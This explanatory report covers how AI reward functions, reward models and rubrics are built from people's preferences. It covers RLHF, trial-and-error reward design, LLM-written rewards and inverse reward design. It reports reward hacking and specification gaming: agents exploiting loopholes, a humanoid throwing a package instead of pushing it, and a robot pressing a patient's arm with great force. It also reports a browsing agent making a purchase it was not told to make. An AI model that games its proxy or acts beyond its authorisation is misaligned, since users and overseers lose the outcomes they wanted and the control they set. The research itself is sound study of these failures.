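# How Designers of AI Rewards and Feedback Learn What People Want

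## From what someone wants to a training signal

In AI design, elicitation is any procedure for getting people to disclose what they want. Developers need it because they train and judge their systems by numbers, such as points in a simulated task, a predicted rating for an answer, or marks on a written checklist. These numbers are stand-ins for what a person wants, so a system that learns to raise them serves that person only to the extent that higher numbers mean the person gets more of what they want.

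An AI agent can follow a person's request exactly and still not get her what she wants. Suppose a traveller asks an agent, a program that can act on websites for her, for the cheapest flight to a city. The agent buys a $180 ticket with a nineteen-hour layover, although the same page offered a $210 ticket with a two-hour layover. If she would gladly pay $10 to avoid each hour in an airport, the price plus the value of her time comes to $370 for the first ticket and $230 for the second, so she would have preferred the second.

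Agents often make this kind of mistake. In *TREK* (2026), a benchmark for trip-planning agents, one of the two most common failures for every agent was making bookings that met the explicit request but missed an unstated need, such as a pet-friendly hotel for someone travelling with pets. The strongest agent had reduced every kind of failure except this one. An agent can sometimes prevent it by asking a question. In one run of *UserBench* (2025), another travel test, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet asked whether the user would accept a longer layover to save money.

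AI agents also make mistakes with real purchases. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* asked Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" (as quoted in the AI Incident Database). According to his account in the NZ Herald, Operator found a dozen for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved to another site and, without being told to buy anything, bought a dozen for $13.19 plus a $3 tip.

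### True objective and proxy reward

The true objective is what the person setting the task wants, whether or not she can put it into words. The proxy reward is the measurable reward on which developers train the system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) represents them as two functions, r* and r̂, each of which gives a number to every possible outcome. The agent never receives r*. It adopts whichever policy (what it does in each situation) scores highest on r̂. All the information r̂ contains about r* has to come through a message from the designer, which elicitation supplies as code, example choices or text. Marklund and colleagues prove that a message of k bits can put at most k bits of information about r* into r̂.

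Economists know a similar problem from employment, where a bonus scheme rewards something close to what the employer wants, but not the same. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) uses their principal-agent model, with a proxy that covers only some of the attributes the principal cares about. In the flight example, the proxy covers price but leaves out hours. But a proxy can include every relevant attribute and still go wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an assistant that learns from a user's past bookings how much she minds cost, stops and night flights. It learns weights that fit all of those bookings, but when given a new set of flights, it picks the worst one by her true preferences.

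A proxy reward usually takes one of three forms. The first is a reward function, a rule, usually written by the developer, that gives a number to each step or outcome of an agent's behaviour. One complete run of the agent is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use the example of a car journey. Driving smoothly matters because it spares passengers discomfort. No instrument on the car measures discomfort, so the developer uses a passenger satisfaction score instead. For the aim of avoiding collisions, Shi and Knox substitute peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The reward is then a weighted sum of such measurements. An agent can raise a measurement without serving the aim behind it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects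 cases of this, reports that most experienced developers now expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

A reward model is trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. It suits tasks where a developer can recognise a good result but cannot write a rule for one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on training from human feedback, gives the core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who save money by having another language model, rather than people, do some of the rating.

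A rubric is a list of written criteria with scales or weights. Some criteria call for a grade and others for a plain yes or no. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace how rubrics moved from evaluating language models to training them, and they count among the types of rubric one that tries to capture what users expect but never state. To turn a rubric into a reward, an evaluator, often another language model, scores the output on each criterion, and the developer adds up the scores by weight:

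reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

A rubric for the booking agent might give 2 points for stating the full price, 3 for avoiding layovers over four hours and 5 for asking before it pays. An agent that states the price and asks first, but proposes the nineteen-hour layover, earns 7 out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the right-or-wrong check developers use for mathematics is a rubric with a single criterion. A reward can also combine several forms. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues imagine one that combines a count of passed tests, a model of human judgements and a written constitution of principles.

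### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function to write.

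Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written requests. They first had contractors write model answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then came RLHF proper:

1. The developer samples several outputs from the model for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues took between four and nine.
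2. Raters, the people who score or compare outputs to produce data, rank them. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, so that it gives the preferred output of each pair the higher score.
4. The developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, less a penalty for straying from the model it started as. Without the penalty, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, training may exploit the reward model's weaknesses and improve nothing that people care about.

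The developer can then sample from the improved model and go round again.

The third step needs a preference model, an assumed formula linking the scores, which nobody sees, to the choices, which raters record. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. When A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 1/1.37, so raters should pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

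Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the developer computes the probability that the current scores gave it and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 4 and 3 fit the data exactly as well as 104 and 103, and a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

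The formula makes the rather generous assumption that raters almost never err when one output is far better. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. The formula also gives each output a single number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that this number has to compress, and nobody can recover from the number alone how a rater traded one against another.

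### Whose objective it is

"What people want" can refer to the wants of several groups, which this report has not distinguished so far. The developer designs the reward, the feedback task or the criteria. The user works with the finished system. The rater is often neither a developer nor a user. Other people never use the system but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer's model summarises.

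Ouyang and colleagues describe how these people differed in their own project. About 40 contractors produced the ratings, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, whose wishes may conflict with those of their own users. For example, a company may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want. The raters had to guess what the writer of a prompt had in mind, usually without seeing where the prompt came from.

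A rater can follow instructions and still misreport what users want. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved, although, as the researchers note, the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect that raters tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If so, a rater who ranked the cautious answer above the blunt one was following the instruction, but the comparison was recorded as evidence of which answer people prefer. This explanation is plausible, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test it, and they say that the effect of different instructions needs more study. Their own instructions told raters to put helpfulness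 to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a rater could reverse a verdict even if their opinion of the answers had not changed.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces such confusion to an unanswered question about what raters are for. They may be extending the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for, in which case the developer can overrule them at will. They may be supplying evidence about whether an answer is true or what the community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public. Each role calls for a different question. "Which best fits company policy?" suits raters who apply the developer's judgement, while whether most people would find an output offensive suits raters who supply evidence about the community. InstructGPT's raters had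 to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that this left them unsure whose idea of harm to apply.

If users rated the answers themselves, at least no one else would have to guess what they meant. *Users as Annotators* (2025) says that users know their own subjects better than hired raters do, but have no incentive to rate carefully, and that some will click at random. It proposes showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and keeping labels only from users who favour the stronger model more often than chance. This filter assumes that an attentive user would want the stronger model's answers.

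A person's answer can express a stated or a revealed preference. A stated preference is what she says she wants in a survey, an instruction or an interview. A revealed preference is what her choices or ratings of specific options imply she wants. If she asks for the cheapest flight but then picks a $210 ticket over a cheaper one, her choice reveals a different preference from the one she stated.

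### Testing without a known answer

Designers cannot look up the true objective and check the proxy against it, whatever elicitation method they use. Christiano and colleagues could score their agents on standard robot tasks and games because those tasks already had a reward. They hid the reward from the agents, trained them on people's comparisons, and then measured how much of it the agents had earned. The backflip had no such reward, so the researchers could only watch the robot and judge.

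Another approach is to invent the objective. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) sets up a flight-booking game in which the user's reward is a weighted sum with eight weights. The user describes the best of three flights, for example as "the flight with the most stops", and in later rounds the assistant must choose among new flights or ask for another description. Each description reveals only part of the information about the weights, but the experimenters know all eight, so they can measure how much the assistant has inferred. Real travellers' preferences are not defined by eight known weights, so success in the game shows only that a method can recover a simple objective where one exists.

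With real people, the usual substitute is to test whether the method predicts choices left out of its training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, fitted reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen raters' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they were fitted on. The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a single set of scores could not have predicted their choices much better.

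*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information and the other did not. A reward model with weighted criteria correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by participants it had not been trained on, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

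The model's 72.8% covers only pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". On those pairs, returning participants repeated their own choice 73.9% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the model knew people better than they knew themselves. The 73.9% rests on only 46 comparisons and could easily be off by a dozen points. A predictor could also score higher than that. If each answer reflects a settled preference apart from occasional independent slips, 74% agreement between two sittings implies that any one answer matches the settled preference about 85% of the time, and an ideal predictor could score that high.

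Checking a proxy's predictions also tests it only against more judgments of the same kind. If every rater has instructions to reward hedging, a reward model could predict their choices perfectly and still give a lower score to the answer that says the pumpkin explodes.

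## How developers write reward functions by trial and error

A developer who writes a reward function by hand, with no raters whose choices she can predict, usually checks it by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. She starts with a guess, often a weighted sum of a few measurements. If the agent's behaviour looks wrong, or a separate measure of performance stays low, she changes a weight or adds a term and trains again. She stops when the agent satisfies her or she runs out of time.

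In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest one by trial and error. To evaluate it, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a measure of performance. Fifteen had started from a reward function that someone else had written, and only ten from a statement of what the task should achieve. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole and rewritten the reward function to close it.

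### The Hungry-Thirsty experiments

To find out what this process produces, Booth and colleagues used a task small enough for a computer to work out the right behaviour. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty. It removes hunger for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

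An obvious reward gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Developers often add rewards for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A developer might also reward the agent for not being thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat. A reward function for this task therefore consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

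Booth and colleagues first tested whether a reward that works with one learning set-up also works with another. They gave each of the four numbers one of nine values from −1 to 1 and removed the combinations that obviously fail, which left 5,196 reward functions. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to train ten agents on each function, and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

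The two rankings were almost unrelated. One of the settings was the discount factor, which determines how much less the algorithm counts a reward for each step it lies in the future. Changing it from 0.99 to 0.8 produced rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a reward that beat another under the first setting had about a 53.5% chance of beating it under the second. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11.

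Switching algorithms had much the same effect. The researchers trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards that people had written. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation between the two algorithms' results was between −0.08 and 0.13. With one reward, the agent spent 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes when trained with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 steps when trained with A2C.

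Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted when it performs better than some alternative in the set-up where the developer tuned it but worse than that alternative across a wider range of set-ups. The discount-factor result is slightly ambiguous evidence of this because the discount factor also changes the total that the algorithm maximises, so the best behaviour under the same reward can differ between 0.8 and 0.99. The learning rate doesn't change the goal, though, and its correlation was about as weak. A comparison between two algorithms is therefore unfair if someone tuned the reward with only one of them. The researchers recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

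The researchers then watched 30 people, most of them doctoral students with experience of reinforcement learning, choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Participants had an hour and thought aloud as they worked. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four grid. On average, people tried 4.1 different rewards. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the obvious reward.

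Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards by computing the best policy under each and checking whether it prevented hunger as well as the best policy under the obvious reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The instructions asked for a reward that worked in every layout, so the other 16 participants (53%) had written one that did not encode the task and would have led even a perfect learning algorithm to a worse policy.

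The study also reports that 68% of participants overfitted their reward. This figure covers the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 of whom had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger under DDQN and submitted one that gave 1,031. But the more rewards someone tries, and the more algorithms the researchers test them on, the more likely it is that a discarded reward will beat the final one with at least one algorithm. The test also ignored the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it doesn't show that the final reward suited those any better than the discarded one did. When the researchers compared averages over all three algorithms instead, the figure fell to 11 of 24, or 46%.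 The 53% figure is more reliable because it depends only on the reward and the participant's own discount factor.

### Scoring states when the algorithm adds them up

Booth and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found a common cause for the invalid rewards. Most participants (83%) had set their numbers by judging how good each state was compared with the others. A learning algorithm instead maximises the return, the sum of rewards over a whole trajectory, so a mediocre state that the agent can occupy indefinitely may add more to the return than an excellent state that is harder to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned this.

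One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved a reward of 1, that being both was worst and deserved −1, and that quenching thirst mattered more than satisfying hunger. This ranking seems reasonable, but under the resulting reward function, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a developer gives −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.9 to being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 to not being hungry. Food and water are four moves apart. An agent that stays at the water has on average ten steps without thirst, then one thirsty step before it drinks again. An agent that does the task properly eats for ten steps, walks four steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, drinks, and walks four steps back while only hungry. Their average rewards per step are:

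staying at the water: (10 × 0.9 − 1) / 11 ≈ 0.73

eating and drinking: (10 × 1 − 4 × 1 + 5 × 0.9) / 19 ≈ 0.55

The agent that never eats earns more reward, even though it scores zero on the real objective and the other agent is not hungry for ten of every nineteen steps. The calculation ignores discounting and assumes that thirst always arrives after exactly ten steps of eating. In the real task, there is a 34% chance that thirst arrives on the walk back to the food, which would make eating look even worse.

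The developer could repair this reward without changing the order of the states. On the same assumptions, eating yields more reward whenever the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is below about 0.63. This threshold falls as food and water get farther apart, from about 0.75 at three moves to 0.22 at nine, the shortest and longest distances on the study's smaller grid. A developer who chose 0.5 and watched her agent only in layouts with food and water close together would see it behave perfectly. One participant used 0.5 for this state, in a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

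Rewards in published research on self-driving cars have the same fault. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of two trajectories, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. Such a reward is easy to write by accident. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a collision, crashing halfway through a ten-kilometre trip earns 2 points and staying parked earns none.

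A penalty of 50 points would put the parked car ahead, but the size of the penalty also determines how much risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which each reward makes driving and staying parked equally good. The example gives 1 point per kilometre, so with a 50-point penalty that rate is one crash every 50 kilometres, and a developer who wants no more than one crash in a million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points. Even the strictest of the nine rewards scores driving above parking at 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. These were research prototypes, and one was for a racing video game, which nobody should hold to the standards of a public road.

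One argument for mild penalties is that an agent crashes constantly when it starts learning, so a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the developer can start with a small penalty and raise it during training, as long as it ends at the value she intends.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. This method removes the faults that show up in the behaviour a developer happens to watch, which may explain why the review found no spectacular loopholes, such as a car circling forever to collect points for progress. A developer is less likely to notice a collision penalty that is thousands of times too small, because a clumsy agent crashes under any penalty and a crash looks like a failure of learning.

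Watching the agent can also change the developer's mind about what she wants. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in that case, if she changes the reward only to match her new understanding of good performance. She is then using trial and error to elicit her own preferences. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the objective instead of a full statement of it.

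### Language models in the loop

Language models can now do most of this work. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a simulated robot task and the simulator's source code, and asked it for 16 reward functions. Their system trained a policy on each, kept the reward whose policy did best, and returned it to GPT-4 with a report of how the value of each term had changed during training. After five rounds, the rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Rewards that GPT-4 developed from an expert's reward did better than those written by either alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

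Many variants followed, each with its own tests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing them. BIRD represents 14 published methods as different settings of one loop. The researchers ran six of the methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward function. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four.

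REvolve, which evolves new reward functions from several populations of old ones, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. The original REvolve ranks policies by people's preferences between videos, but the benchmark used a version that ranks them by an automatic score.

The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

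- during training, keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking rewards by whether the policy succeeded at the task;
- letting the model see the last four turns of its own work.

Tips on reward writing and elaborate population searches were among the 26 without a clear benefit. The researchers then tried 24 combinations on four tasks and added five simple choices to one existing method. The result outranked every published method except REvolve, and a version that used the benchmark's own reward to rank candidates outranked REvolve too. Both results held when the four tasks used in those trials were excluded. Intuitions about how to improve the loop seem about as unreliable as intuitions about rewards.

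The revisions improved the policies' performance on the benchmark but did not bring the models' rewards closer to the ones experts had written for these tasks. The researchers measured the distance between the two sets of rewards in 40 combinations of method and task, covering ten simple manipulation tasks. From the first round to the last, the distance shrank significantly in one combination and grew in ten. The experts' rewards are also proxies, so moving away from them is not necessarily a loss.

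### Whether the policies did what people meant

All of these comparisons use the benchmarks' own scores. To check them, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated every clip for completion (whether the robot had achieved the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it had done so in the way they expected). On clips that both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness.

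Their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores fairly well on simple manipulation tasks such as opening a drawer, with a correlation of 0.78. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, the correlation was 0.26. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In another group of tasks, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

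The study is very small, and both raters helped write the paper and knew its purpose. The naturalness correlation comes from 17 clips, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the gap between 0.54 and 0.83 could be chance. Part of the disagreement comes from each rater's own inconsistency. On 16 clips shown a second time without warning, a rater's two naturalness ratings correlated at only 0.71. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the sample can't show how often high-scoring policies behave strangely. The humanoid result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on fine judgements. The researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops backwards and one that rocks on the spot, and both earned about as much reference reward as the best learned ones.

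### What automation leaves to people

Booth and colleagues' participants did worst at turning a goal into numbers whose sum favours the right behaviour, and automation takes over that task. It still needs a statement of the goal and a way to tell whether a policy has reached it. In Eureka, people supplied these as a written task description and a fitness score that the search tried to raise. If either omits something the developer cares about, writing more reward functions will not correct the omission.

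A numerical score can leave out parts of the task description. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told Eureka to have a humanoid walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka produced rewards that led the humanoid to throw the package instead. Its feedback was only numerical, and throwing the package got it to the target just as pushing would. The researchers' own system, RDA, uses a model that can interpret images to score each policy's behavior on every part of the instruction. When the model detected that the humanoid was leaning on the package with its torso, it rewrote the reward so that forward motion counted only with both hands in contact. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for agreement with the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success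 rate was slightly lower.

Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to run RDA and had GPT-4.1, rather than a person, give those marks, so one model measured the improvement in work that another had supervised. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives some reason for caution. On policies with high benchmark scores, its model judge was off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The researchers also found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and, by looking at the clips themselves, that some camera angles hid the outcome the judge was supposed to assess.

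People leave other details out of the description entirely. Those who ask for a robot that walks seldom add that it should face forwards. In a further test of Eureka, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and typed comments on its gait, which GPT-4 used to revise the reward. Through these comments, the person asked for a safe and stable gait, which nobody had specified at the start. The new humanoid ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 people new to the task preferred it to the one Eureka had produced from the fitness score alone.

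*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a person's comments to design rewards for racing agents, without any fitness score. The system first discards candidate rewards that disagree with earlier judgements, using a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. After training, a model compares the agents in pairs, and a person comments on the winner before the next round. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent trained with a reward that experts had refined by hand over a long period. The researchers argue that language is too vague to convey an objective that exists only in the user's mind, and that users refine their own idea of a good driver by watching the agents drive. One of the researchers acted as the user in the experiments, so they have not shown that the method works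 for someone who cannot already say what good racing looks like.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots, cars and grids, where a developer can watch a whole run in a minute or two. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of models trained to write and repair code, also lists proxies drifting from the developer's aims as a common failure. The code these models produce may be thousands of lines long, and a developer who only skims it learns much less from each round.

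## Checking a written reward against the designer's judgement

A developer can learn something from the reward she wrote even if she learns little from watching her agent. Inverse reward design infers the objectives that could have led someone to write a given reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's ranking.

### Inverse reward design

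*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for reaching the target and for driving on dirt rather than grass, and it behaves well on her training maps. But she never thought of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through the lava it later meets.

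The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a proxy reward to the extent that it produces good results, by her true objective, in the training environment. With r* for the true objective and r̂ for the proxy, as before,

P(r̂ | r*) ∝ exp(β × R)

Here R is the expected true return of the behaviour that r̂ produces in training, and β is the designer's assumed skill. Suppose two proxies lead to behaviour worth 5 and 3 by Alice's true objective. If β is 1, she is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write the better one. If β is 3, she is about 400 times as likely, and if β is 0, she picks at random.

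The robot has r̂ and needs r*, so it inverts the formula with Bayes' rule:

P(r* | r̂) ∝ P(r̂ | r*) × P(r*)

P(r*) is the prior, or how plausible each candidate objective was before Alice wrote anything. Most of the computation goes into turning the first formula into a true probability. For each candidate objective, the robot has to add up a term for every proxy Alice might have written, and each term requires working out how a robot with that proxy would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the sum by sampling proxies. They also tried a shortcut that treats the proxy as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

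No route on the training maps crosses lava, so changing the lava weight in r* doesn't change any of the returns. Every lava weight therefore has the same likelihood, and the robot's beliefs about lava remain the same as its prior. If weights of +1, 0 and −10 were equally plausible at the start, they are still equally plausible after Alice writes her reward, even if she gave lava a weight of 0.

Suppose that on a new map the target is worth 20 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes six steps, one of them onto lava, and a detour takes ten. The direct route is worth 15, 14 or 4, depending on which of the three candidate lava weights is correct, and the detour is always worth 10. A robot that takes Alice's lava weight of 0 literally crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the three candidate weights also crosses, because the direct route's average value is 11. Hadfield-Menell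 and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

The robot's caution depends on the prior. If the lowest candidate were −3 instead of −10, the direct route would be worth at least 11 and the robot would cross. The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it would steer around a giant pot of gold for the same reason it steers around lava. They expect robots will need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer more questions.

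A robot that plans for the worst case also needs a reference point to compare each route with, because rewards have meaning only in comparison. The choice of reference point affects what the robot does. The researchers tried three, and the average behaviour on the training maps worked best. With that reference point, a robot in doubt falls back on something like what Alice has already seen.

In simulated tests on maps with 5% lava, robots using the method entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In one version, lava gave the same readings as the target on one sensor and the same readings as grass on another. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that matched on both. In the hardest version, it received 50 raw measurements for each square instead of a terrain label. It still tended to avoid lava,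 but did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The researchers chose all the proxies themselves or drew them at random, so these tests show that the inference and planning work, but they don't show that real designers behave as the formula assumes.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

A finished reward is evidence only of what the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-shopping agent. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts the weights on price and layovers until the agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she never notices that she forgot about night flights. Inverse reward design can't recover her preference against night flights, because the best flight in training gives no evidence of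 it.

Their system instead asks Alice to choose between reward functions, such as one that leads to a $6 night flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but by choosing the reward that leads to the daytime flight, Alice shows that she minds flying at night. The system looks for the question whose answer it can least predict, after discounting questions that Alice would answer more or less at random. Questions about inferior options can be very informative. A perfectly rational designer picking the best of ten rewards can give only ten different answers, while comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal any of 3,628,800 complete orderings.

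In simulation, asking about small, randomly chosen sets of rewards led to lower regret (the gap between the agent's true return and the best possible) than the original method after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions to be informative lowered regret further. But the simulated Alice answered exactly as the formula predicts, with the same β that the system assumed, which real designers won't do.

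If the training environment has no lava, these questions can't reveal anything about it either. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for new environments in which the current proxy does badly and shows them to the designer. Robotics experts confirmed that the environments it found led to undesirable behaviour. The search needs a realistic range of environments, so someone must still have thought to include lava.

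Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same inference to make rewards easier to write. A designer usually looks for one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let her write a separate reward for each. They then multiply the likelihoods to find objectives that would explain all of them:

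P(r* | r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ) ∝ P(r̂₁ | r*) × … × P(r̂ₙ | r*) × P(r*)

Researchers compared writing separate rewards with writing a single reward, testing 30 people on a grid-navigation task and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants set the weights with sliders. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The separate rewards still did better when the researchers applied similar inference to the single reward, so the inference accounts for only part of the benefit.

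Further experiments tested 20 people on each set of grid maps. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each map was about as hard as the whole problem. The saving in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

In all of these studies, participants could see the path they had to reproduce. The results therefore apply to turning a known goal into numbers, the step that Booth and colleagues' participants found hardest. They don't show whether the method helps a designer who is still working out what the robot should do.

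### When the designer's errors do not fit the model

The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes they are independent slips that become rarer as their consequences get worse. Designers also make systematic mistakes. One of Booth and colleagues' participants scored each state separately and wrote a reward under which the best policy was to drink forever. Inverse reward design would treat the drinking as evidence that this person wants an agent that drinks, and a higher β would give that evidence more weight.

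Studies show that a wrong model of people's errors can badly distort what a system infers from their behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one farther away. A system that assumes she errs only at random infers that the farther reward can't be worth much more to her. In simulations, assuming the wrong kind of error harmed inference far more than any of the errors did when the system modelled them correctly.

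A system can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys the product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. If a robot assumes she compared both, it concludes that she values packaging. In the most extreme case, her true reward would rank her choice last among the options the robot assumes she had, so the robot moves towards the opposite of what she wants. The same could happen in inverse reward design if a system assumed that a designer could have written any reward when her software offered only four sliders.

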